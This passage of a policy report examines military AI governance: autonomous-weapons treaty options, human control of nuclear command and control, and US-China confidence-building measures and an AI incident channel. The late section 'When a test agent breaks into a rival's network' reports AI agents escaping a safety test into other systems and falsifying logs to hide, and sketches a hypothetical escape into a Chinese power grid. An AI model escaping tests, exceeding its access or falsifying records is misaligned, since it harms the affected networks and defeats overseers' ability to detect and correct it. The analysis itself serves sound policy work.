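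An Assembly process would include the more than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) argues that it could also cover subjects the CCW talks have neglected, such as human rights and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. The ICRC worries in particular about police use of these weapons, because human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

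Most states have nevertheless kept the discussions in the CCW. Russia says discussing autonomous weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive. The November mandate gives undecided governments a reason to wait until 2028, which suits states that want no treaty.

Willing states could also write a treaty outside the UN, as they did twice when dissatisfied with the CCW. In May 1996, CCW members agreed on landmine rules that many governments considered too weak. That October, Canada invited supporters of a ban to write their own treaty, which they adopted in September 1997. In February 2007, Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and states adopted a treaty 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited that 15-month figure when she criticised the American proposal for five years of talks. Both processes moved quickly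 largely because the states involved already agreed on the goal and no opponent had a veto.

CCW members have also used consensus to agree on a ban. In 1995, they prohibited lasers designed to blind people, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted the protocol. But armies had barely begun to field such lasers and could easily do without them, while few commanders would say the same of drones that keep working after an enemy jams their radio link.

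### Whether a treaty without the main powers would restrain them

Supporters of a separate treaty can point out that earlier treaties affected states that never joined them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, partly because the political climate made it hard to get foreign sales approved. Loitering munitions are also exported, so if most potential buyers had to demand proof of testing or refuse weapons that target people, manufacturers in non-member states would have a commercial reason to comply. A treaty could also complicate joint operations, because an ally that had joined might refuse to host or help launch weapons it had promised not to use.

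The war in Ukraine is the main evidence against this view. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions there on a large scale, and the United States has sent both to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the landmine treaty. They had accepted a ban that Russia rejected, and decided that keeping to it had become too great a risk to their security. Poland also abstained on resolution 80/57, which suggests that some of the same governments would hesitate to join a treaty on autonomous weapons.

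Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict by treaty than mines because they are probably more valuable to a major power and cheating is easier to hide. Inspectors can watch a state blow up its stock of mines, but they cannot see a change in a munition's software.

A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would therefore do little to restrain them in a war against each other. It might do more to slow sales to smaller armies and armed groups, especially if it covered the transfers that the September text left out. Its effect would depend heavily on Britain, France and Germany, which all joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties and whose forces often operate alongside American ones.

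Those three governments also determine how much pressure the CCW is under before 2028. Russia wants to keep the talks there, so it would have a reason to make concessions if other states credibly threatened to move them elsewhere. That threat is weak while the three governments, which are among Europe's strongest military powers, prefer a non-binding text.

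## Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States opposes a treaty that would require human control of autonomous weapons, but since 2022 it has promised to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons. Britain and France made the same promise. In 2024 China agreed to a narrower version that covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, though software can influence a great deal before a leader makes that decision.

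### From a sensor to a launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order and carry out the release of its own nuclear weapons. The table divides it into six stages. Several of the AI uses listed in the table come from NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do | Would a promise that humans decide on use cover this? |
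|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars look for missile launches | Pick out a launch from background heat and clutter | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the warning is real and how large the attack is | Combine data from several sensors and estimate the targets | No |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader on the options | Rank the options and predict the enemy's response | No |
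| Decision | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Decide in the leader's place | Yes |
| Order | Staff authenticate the order and send it to the forces | Monitor the network and route messages around damage | No |
| Release | Crews launch the weapons | Launch automatically after an attack, or steer an uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicle | Automatic launch, yes; steering, no |

A president who makes the decision alone can fully keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, even when software has shaped almost everything the president knows. For example, one program might rate an attack as 97% certain and another might list retaliation as the first option, with eight minutes left to decide. This influence is a concern because language models playing national leaders in war games have been quick to choose nuclear weapons.

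Rautenbach notes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022) that nuclear weapons systems have used automation and basic AI for decades. He thinks machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but that its limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use subtly and without warning. According to *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), today's deep learning models are a larger problem than the older techniques already in these systems.

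The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) points out that AI's risks and benefits are hard to separate because both come from the same technical features. Speed, for example, can give a leader either more or less time to think. NTI finds it hard to justify fighting a nuclear war at machine speed, since nuclear weapons exist mainly to deter. This is a strong argument against automating the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not against faster warning.

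The Soviet Union came fairly close to automating nuclear launch with Perimeter, a system it put into service in the 1980s. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it passed authority to a small crew in a bunker, who could order a retaliatory launch. It is debatable whether this counts as human control, because the crew would have made the final decision but relied on the system to determine whether their government had been destroyed.

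### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a warning system makes 100 checks a day and wrongly reports an attack once in 10,000 checks. It makes 36,500 checks a year, so it produces 3.65 false alarms a year, or 365 in a century. Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century on average and that the system always detects it. The share of alarms that are real is then

1 / (365 + 1) ≈ 0.27%.

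An officer who knows only that the alarm has gone off should therefore be more than 99% sure that it is false. The system is quite accurate, but real attacks are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Software that made a tenth as many errors would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.7%.

A second sensor that works on a different principle can help more. For example, satellites detect the heat of a launch, while radar detects the missile itself. In the table, the second sensor confirms every real attack and, unless it shares a fault with the first, wrongly confirms one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms. The officer also recognises every real attack.

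| Arrangement | False alarms per century | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 365 | 0.27% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the errors | 36.5 | 2.7% |
| Two independent sensors | 3.65 | 22% |
| Two sensors, with a shared fault behind 10% of the first one's false alarms | About 40 | 2.5% |
| Two independent sensors and an officer who catches 90% of the remaining false alarms | 0.37 | 73% |
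| Two independent sensors and an officer who catches 50% of them | 1.8 | 35% |

A second sensor loses most of its benefit if it shares a fault with the first, and AI could introduce such a fault. If the same model interprets both the satellite and radar data, one weakness in the model can produce matching errors. Something similar happened without AI in November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live computers at the US air defence headquarters. Screens in several command posts showed the same huge Soviet attack, but only because they had the same source. Officers realised the alarm was false when they checked the satellites and radars directly.

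The officer's contribution also depends on being able to judge independently of the software. Officers who can see the original sensor data may notice what the software missed, but its conclusion alone gives them little basis for checking it. Automation bias could cut the share of remaining false alarms that officers catch from 90% to 50%.

These checks can delay or block warning of a real attack. If the second sensor missed 10% of real attacks, a state that required its confirmation would get no confirmed warning of those attacks. Each check also takes up part of the roughly half hour an intercontinental missile needs to arrive. A state whose weapons could survive a first strike can wait, but one that expects to lose them has a reason to cut the checks short.

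An attack is more likely during a crisis, so a larger share of alarms would be real. With one sensor, if the chance of an attack on a given day rose to 1 in 1,000, about 9% of that day's alarms would be real, and at 1 in 100, half would be. Officers should take alarms more seriously at such times, but many would still be false, and the pressure to act would be much greater.

All of these rates are invented. Nobody can measure how reliably a system detects a large nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one, so developers have to train and test the software on simulations.

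### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very tense. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

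Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be a false alarm, was responsible for assessing warnings and had no authority to launch anything. A government could give that job to software and still keep a promise that humans will decide on nuclear use.

Petrov's decision doesn't show that people always judge attack warnings better than computers. He later suggested that other officers on the rota might have reported an attack. His reasoning about the number of missiles is also simple enough to program, if designers think of it. But unlike the satellite system, he had a general sense of how a nuclear war would begin, which let him doubt a reading that the computer rated as highly reliable.

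Petrov's successors may have a harder task. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto says governments that adopt AI have to interpret other states' intentions and also keep track of how complex systems behave. Petrov had to ask whether the satellite was broken, but an officer today might also have to ask whether a model had been trained on similar data, and would have only a few minutes to find out. Fausto accepts that AI could identify threats more accurately.

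### What governments have promised

In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France pledged human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning, assessment and advice, although each government can decide which actions are "critical". The United States repeated the pledge in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the final version that November.

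In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) calls this the first such statement by the two countries and reports that an official Chinese summary echoed it. China had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and the formal US-Chinese talks on AI that May were not thought to have covered nuclear decisions. The statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it omits the actions that inform a decision, but it is harder for either government to deny because both put it in writing.

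In 2025, Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" until states eliminate the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, it also encourages states to study the dangers together. It is unclear whether the Assembly will adopt a follow-up resolution in 2026.

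Other forums have added little. The next NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI, including in early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

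### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

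The Chinese readout is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not mention military or nuclear decisions, and it presents the idea as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the two leaders. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

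Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since governments often leave things out of readouts. But in a dispute, China could point to its own text, which commits it to almost nothing.

Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all major military operations, which surely include nuclear strikes, although he did not say so. His mention of nuclear weapons concerned a separate discussion about containing the growth of arsenals, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). But "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", because an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is still involved.

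Putin joined the two leaders later that day, and the three issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that they also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. None of the declaration's four points concerns AI, so the leaders passed up a chance to extend the 2024 statement to Russia. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the nuclear sentence as a recycled vow from 1985. That seems fair, though the promised talks could still cover AI if the three governments wanted.

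### Why nuclear powers opposed resolution 80/23

Six of the nine votes against the resolution came from nuclear-armed states: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also opposed it, according to the United Nations. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it. In October 2026, India told the UN that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that AI in nuclear command raises "real questions" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

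The United States opposed the Assembly's general text on military AI that year, saying that trying to settle AI's future at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty, according to Bjertén and Varella's *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (2025). The same reasoning would lead it to oppose the nuclear text. Washington had taken the subject seriously under Biden, when the State Department sponsored research on it, including the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023).

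The wording of the nuclear resolution is the most likely reason for the British and French votes. Distrust of the UN does not explain them, because neither country opposed or abstained on the general text. Their 2022 pledge applies to "critical" actions, but the resolution's operative paragraph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) has no such qualifier. Read literally, it requires human oversight even of software that reroutes messages around a broken cable, a requirement that a government could object to while accepting human control of every launch decision.

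The link to disarmament may have mattered too. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. But the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China accepted nearly the same sentence at the 2010 NPT review conference, so it probably was not decisive by itself. It may have been less acceptable in a resolution where states without nuclear weapons made demands about how nuclear-armed states manage their arsenals. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the divide between these two groups among the resolution's main limits, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

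Another possibility is that these governments want to keep their options open. They may not know which uses of AI they will want in ten years, and a rule that covers whole systems could restrict uses they consider harmless or even good for safety. The abstentions are harder to interpret, but Bjertén and Varella say some came from allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection. Those allies would have had an obvious reason not to vote against that country.

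### Whether the promise can be checked

At present, no outsider could confirm that a state is keeping a promise to leave humans in control of its nuclear weapons. An inspector would need to see warning software, communication links and launch procedures. States guard these closely because an enemy who understood them could try to disable or deceive them. Even an inspector with full access could not tell whether an officer at a console would overrule the warning software in a real emergency.

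States may have little reason to break a commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders have strong reasons to keep that control themselves, and a machine that launched by mistake would bring retaliation on its owner. Cheating in secret would also gain a state little, because an automatic response deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike, for that reason, and kept it secret even though this meant it could not deter an attack.

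Every nuclear state wants to detect an attack sooner and judge it more accurately, and *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* warns that fear of falling behind could push states to adopt AI before anyone has verified its reliability. An unverified promise of human control is therefore least dependable in warning and assessment, where a software error is most likely to mislead a leader.

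Such a promise can still be useful inside a government, because it gives an officer or a legislator grounds to object if a contractor proposes automatic launch. It also gives diplomats agreed wording, though the United States and China have so far made little visible use of it. Two years after Lima, the most recent understanding is broader but less precise, and only one side has described it in any detail. The promise could also do harm if it led the public to believe that AI had no role in nuclear decisions.

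The European Leadership Network suggests a moratorium on using high-risk AI models in nuclear command until states agree on a framework for assessing the risks. For less risky models, it proposes official talks on keeping human control while outside experts discuss practical ways to ensure oversight. The moratorium would be as hard to verify as the existing promises, but a state could sensibly adopt it alone, because an unreliable warning system also endangers the state that uses it.

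More specific promises would be better than another general one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

A state could, for example, promise never to treat an attack as confirmed until two kinds of sensor that share no AI model agree and an officer has looked at the data from each. The United States already relies on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, so this would mostly extend an existing practice to software. Publishing the rule would reveal little to an enemy. Other states could not verify compliance, but their experts could ask how the rule worked and learn something from evasive answers. Trump and Xi are due to meet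 again in Miami in mid-December 2026 and could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing there, stating whether it covers warning and assessment.

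## Confidence-building measures and crisis channels

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that confidence-building measures work "through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits and reductions". They suspect it may be too early to limit military AI by treaty, because governments are still deciding what they want from it. That is a good reason to start with smaller steps, such as warning a neighbour about next week's drone tests, which a government can do without knowing which AI systems it will want in ten years.

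### How information lowers the risk

On 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. American aircraft took off from a carrier to help. Soviet ships nearby could see the planes but didn't know their mission, so President Lyndon Johnson used the four-year-old hotline to Moscow to explain where they were going and why.

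Other measures work before anything has gone wrong. A state's careful testing of its AI does not reassure a rival that cannot see the tests. In the assurance game, where each side rushes only out of fear, both sides hold back once each thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be cautious. Showing a rival some of one's precautions could be enough to raise its estimate above 50%.

Advance notice corrects false beliefs about intent, but it has a drawback that its supporters rarely mention: it makes an unannounced exercise far more alarming than it would be if no exercises were announced. Suppose a state gathers drones near its neighbour's border 100 times over several years, 99 times for exercises and once to prepare an attack. Without notices, the neighbour should give each gathering a 1% chance of preceding an attack. If the state announces 98 of the exercises but forgets one, and does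 not announce the attack, the neighbour can relax about the 98, but each of the two unannounced gatherings now has a 50% chance of preceding an attack.

An attacker can announce an exercise to disguise a deployment. Soviet-led forces held manoeuvres around Czechoslovakia before they invaded it in 1968, and Russia described its build-up in Belarus in early 2022 as an exercise. A useful notice of an exercise therefore includes details that other states can check, such as which units will take part and when they will go home.

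### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other at sea. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low near an American carrier. Either side could have mistaken such an accident for an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Ships following the other side's vessels had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, and they had to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions, and the two navies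 met every year to review complaints.

The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, or set a minimum distance between them. Serious incidents nevertheless became less common. Détente was probably part of the reason, but the agreement's design also helped. Each navy harassed the other, so both gained from the rules. Neither needed inspectors, because its own crews could see when the other side broke the rules. Naval officers handled most complaints, which kept minor collisions from becoming diplomatic disputes.

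The agreement worked less well when a government wanted a collision. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed and the United States said it could pass through. Rules for encounters can prevent misunderstandings, but they cannot resolve disputes over the right of passage.

The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, and in 2014 added memoranda on notice of major military activities and on encounters at sea and in the air. Chinese officials have long complained that such rules make it safer for American forces to patrol near China's coast, which Beijing opposes. The Soviet navy had no equivalent reason to want encounters to stay risky, because it also followed American ships around the world.

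### Rules for machines without crews

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" that would adapt the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous ships and aircraft. When a crewed ship swerves towards another, the other captain has to work out what the first intended, but an autonomous ship may swerve without its owner having intended anything. An agreement could set out how such vehicles should behave at close range and give the two sides a routine way to ask whether a manoeuvre was deliberate.

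Horowitz and Scharre also propose marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are, declaring some areas off limits to autonomous systems, and sharing information about testing. The table lists the main proposals from this literature and from recent US-Chinese talks.

| Measure | What each side discloses | What it gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | What it means by words such as "incident" | Messages that are harder to misread | Each side may keep using its own words |
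| Exchange of testing practice | What kinds of tests it runs, and who can stop a release | Better methods, and some evidence that its rival is careful | A state can describe tests it does not run |
| Notice of exercises | When, where and with what it will train | Fewer false alarms | A false notice can hide an attack |
| Marking of autonomous vehicles | Whether a person is steering | A better idea of whom or what it is facing | A software update can make the marking false |
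| Rules for encounters | How its vehicles will react | Fewer collisions and mistaken shots | A rival can exploit a predictable machine |
| Incident hotline | That something went wrong, and what it affected | A chance to explain before its rival retaliates | The other side may not answer, or may not believe the message |

Marking uncrewed vehicles matters because governments treat them differently from crewed ones. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The same attitude can also make uncrewed vehicles tempting targets. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was nearby, and China returned it five days later. The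 crew would have been much less likely to seize a boat with sailors on board.

Observers can often see whether a vehicle has a crew, but not how autonomous it is. A state could mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous to discourage others from coming close, and outsiders could not prove the marking false.

A rule about behaviour is easier to check, because the other side can see whether the vehicle follows it. If a state announces that its patrol boats will fire only after someone fires on them, a captain nearby has less reason to shoot first. Software may follow such a rule more consistently than a frightened crew would. But an opponent who knows the rule can block or ram the boat without being fired on, so navies will want to keep some rules secret.

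Existing rules on giving notice of military exercises also fit AI badly. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures, states give 42 days' notice of exercises that involve at least 9,000 troops or large numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles or guns. A hundred people could launch several hundred drones without reaching any of these thresholds. Negotiators would have to set a separate threshold for uncrewed vehicles, and even that would not cover an exercise conducted entirely in software.

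### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement light on detail.

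The American and Chinese governments use different names for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes an American fact sheet that refers to "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and reports that the leaders agreed to adopt the term. The Chinese list refers only to AI. Diplomats can easily translate between the two, but an official who receives an urgent message about an "SI incident" might reasonably wonder whether it covers an ordinary coding agent.

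Economic officials lead the AI dialogue between the United States and China. The first round took place in September within the two countries' trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted by Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported. Their frequent meetings are useful, but neither runs an army or a cyber agency. If an American AI system got into a Chinese military network, it would be unclear whether to use the AI channel, the military line or both.

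Before the summit, Bessent said that the two sides had discussed cyberattacks by non-state groups and uncontrolled AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, according to Arab48 (2026). The American document did not specify which agencies would operate the channel or what kinds of incident should trigger it. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, noted that it also gave no starting date.

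Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects unauthorised access by an AI agent to be one likely trigger for using the channel. He thinks both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, whom VOA also interviewed, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

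China seems to want something similar, with more obligations attached. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It reported that time had been short in September and that the November round would take up specifics, including which incidents a state must report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what should happen if it fails to do so. It also said the two sides should define a "major risk" before anything else. Without an agreed threshold, a channel could carry either too many trivial reports or none at all.

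### What has happened since

On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they had agreed to establish the channel, but did not describe it as already running.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Two days later, United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin (2026), still treated that round as upcoming.

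It is unclear whether the round took place. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December, or to have announced that the channel was working or that the military memorandum had been signed. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have decided that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised "exchange", which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the American wording in September. Either way, the public text of the most concrete measure the two countries have agreed on is only a few sentences long. Trump and Xi could add to it at the G20 summit in Miami, which Sky News Arabia (2026) dates to 14–15 December.

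Expectations were modest from the start. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel covered by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship would allow. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead.

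### When a test agent breaks into a rival's network

In 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites. Because the victims were a US-based company and a US ally, there was little reason to suspect an act of war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, doubts that Washington or Beijing would know how to reassure the other if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

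An American company could be testing an agent's ability to find weaknesses in a simulated network when the agent gets out of the test and into the computers of a regional power company in China. An agent being tested in a Chinese laboratory could likewise get into an American hospital's computers.

Ideally, the American company notices the intrusion first, stops the agent and keeps its records. But few people are at work at the weekend, and an agent that falsifies logs, as those in the Hugging Face case tried to do, could hide for days. If Chinese engineers find the agent before the company knows it is missing, the United States will have no explanation to give when China asks.

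The Chinese investigators then trace the intrusion to rented servers in the United States, but they learn little about who is responsible, since intelligence agencies rent servers too. The agent may behave oddly for a spy, perhaps by searching for a file that exists only in the simulation. An investigator might wonder in a calm month whether it had malfunctioned, but during a standoff over Taiwan might suspect that the odd behaviour was a cover for planting something in the power grid.

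Meanwhile, the company has to decide whether to tell its own government. Its lawyers will worry about lawsuits, and without a legal duty to report, they may advise waiting until they know more. Officials in Washington then have to decide whether to tell Beijing. American intelligence agencies might object if they had their own secret access to that power company's network, because a warning would prompt the Chinese to search the network and find it. A threshold based on serious harm would also exclude incidents in which the agent has not damaged anything yet, which is when a warning would be most useful.

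The message has to be specific enough to check and short enough to send quickly. It could give the time of the escape, the addresses the agent used, its assigned task and confirmation that the company had shut it down. China could compare the time and addresses with its own records. The message need not explain how the agent was trained or how it got out. The two governments could agree on a form in advance so that officials would not have to negotiate the wording during an emergency.

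Timing affects whether Beijing believes it. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that after a real accident the United States would send a warning before China complained 60% of the time, whereas after a deliberate attack it would do so only 5% of the time, because a warning would waste the access it had gained. If an early warning arrives, the probability of an accident rises to

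0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 92%.

If the United States explains itself only after China complains, the explanation is much weaker evidence of an accident. By then, China has already gone without an early warning, which happens after 40% of accidents and 95% of attacks. This lowers the probability of an accident from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 30%. The explanation then raises it only to about 32%, because a government that had an accident would always say so, but one that attacked might also claim an accident 90% of the time.

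The last step is the reply, which should acknowledge the warning, describe what the agent had touched and promise not to retaliate while the two sides investigate. But the official on duty may lack the authority to promise this, and accepting an American explanation that proved false could end that official's career. Beijing might also publish the warning to embarrass Washington, which would make American officials more reluctant to send the next one. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that incidents affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders. That would solve the problem of authority if the leaders were willing to talk.

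A state caught hacking could also use a working channel to blame a runaway agent. This excuse would be less attractive if every claim of an accident came with duties, such as helping to remove the intruder and providing a fuller account within a month. Repeated claims of accidents in strategically useful places would also stop being believable.

### Why a line does not ensure an answer

China has left American calls unanswered in several crises. A hotline between the two presidents opened in 1998, but after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999, President Bill Clinton waited a week before President Jiang Zemin would speak to him. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that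 had crossed its territory. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call the same day, but China refused and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

In 2001, Chinese officials probably could not say anything until their leaders had agreed on a position. In 1999 and 2023, they stayed silent to show anger. China has also cancelled routine contacts as punishment. In August 2022, it called off several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. American officials tend to see a hotline as most valuable when relations are worst, but to Chinese leaders, agreeing to talk can look like a favour to the side that caused the crisis.

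This is a strong argument for running the AI channel at a low level. Technicians can exchange network addresses without making a political statement, and their governments can keep them working while ministers refuse to meet. It would also help if the receiving side had to confirm only that a message had arrived and could comment later. Operators on the original Moscow-Washington hotline exchanged test messages every hour, so each side would soon have discovered a broken line or an unstaffed terminal. The new channel could do the same at almost no cost.

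Placing the channel within the trade talks may help it last, since both governments have kept those talks going through several disputes. But a new tariff fight could close the channel for reasons unrelated to AI. A separate written commitment to keep it open during disputes would be more useful than another statement about shared risks.

### Whether disclosure helps a rival

One objection to openness is that it gives away secrets, and Trump has already refused to open up American AI to China. In one theoretical model of a technology race, public information also makes the front-runner cut corners whenever a rival is close behind.

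Both concerns are mainly about how powerful a state's systems are and how it built them, but a company can disclose its safety practices without revealing a model's scores or training methods. For example, it can disclose that it tests agents on isolated networks, that somebody outside the project can stop a test, and that it reports escapes within a day. The United States already seems to draw roughly this distinction between capability and safety practice, because Bessent expects an exchange on testing even though Trump wants no exchange of technology. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This topic is sensible because it concerns procedure and both countries' companies face the problem.

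The distinction is imperfect. If China learned that American companies spent three months testing each model, it would also learn how much time it could gain by skipping the tests. A list of the dangers a company tests for hints at what it expects its models to do. An incident report can reveal more than either. A government whose power company has been hacked already knows about the intrusion, but its experts would learn a good deal about an AI agent from a report that the agent did it alone.

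States can manage much of the risk of leaking sensitive information by choosing what to share. They could describe types of test but withhold the questions, which would also stop a developer from training its model to pass them. An incident report could leave out how the agent escaped, unless the other side needed that information to protect itself. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. Some information would still leak, and a state would have to accept that to avoid being mistaken for an attacker.

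Sharing information about testing may look worse to the weaker side. It can use secrecy to make its rival overestimate it, and an honest account might show how little testing it does. This may be one reason China has talked more about defining risks and reporting incidents than about describing its own procedures. Starting with incident reports suits a weaker state better because it has to disclose something only after a system has failed.

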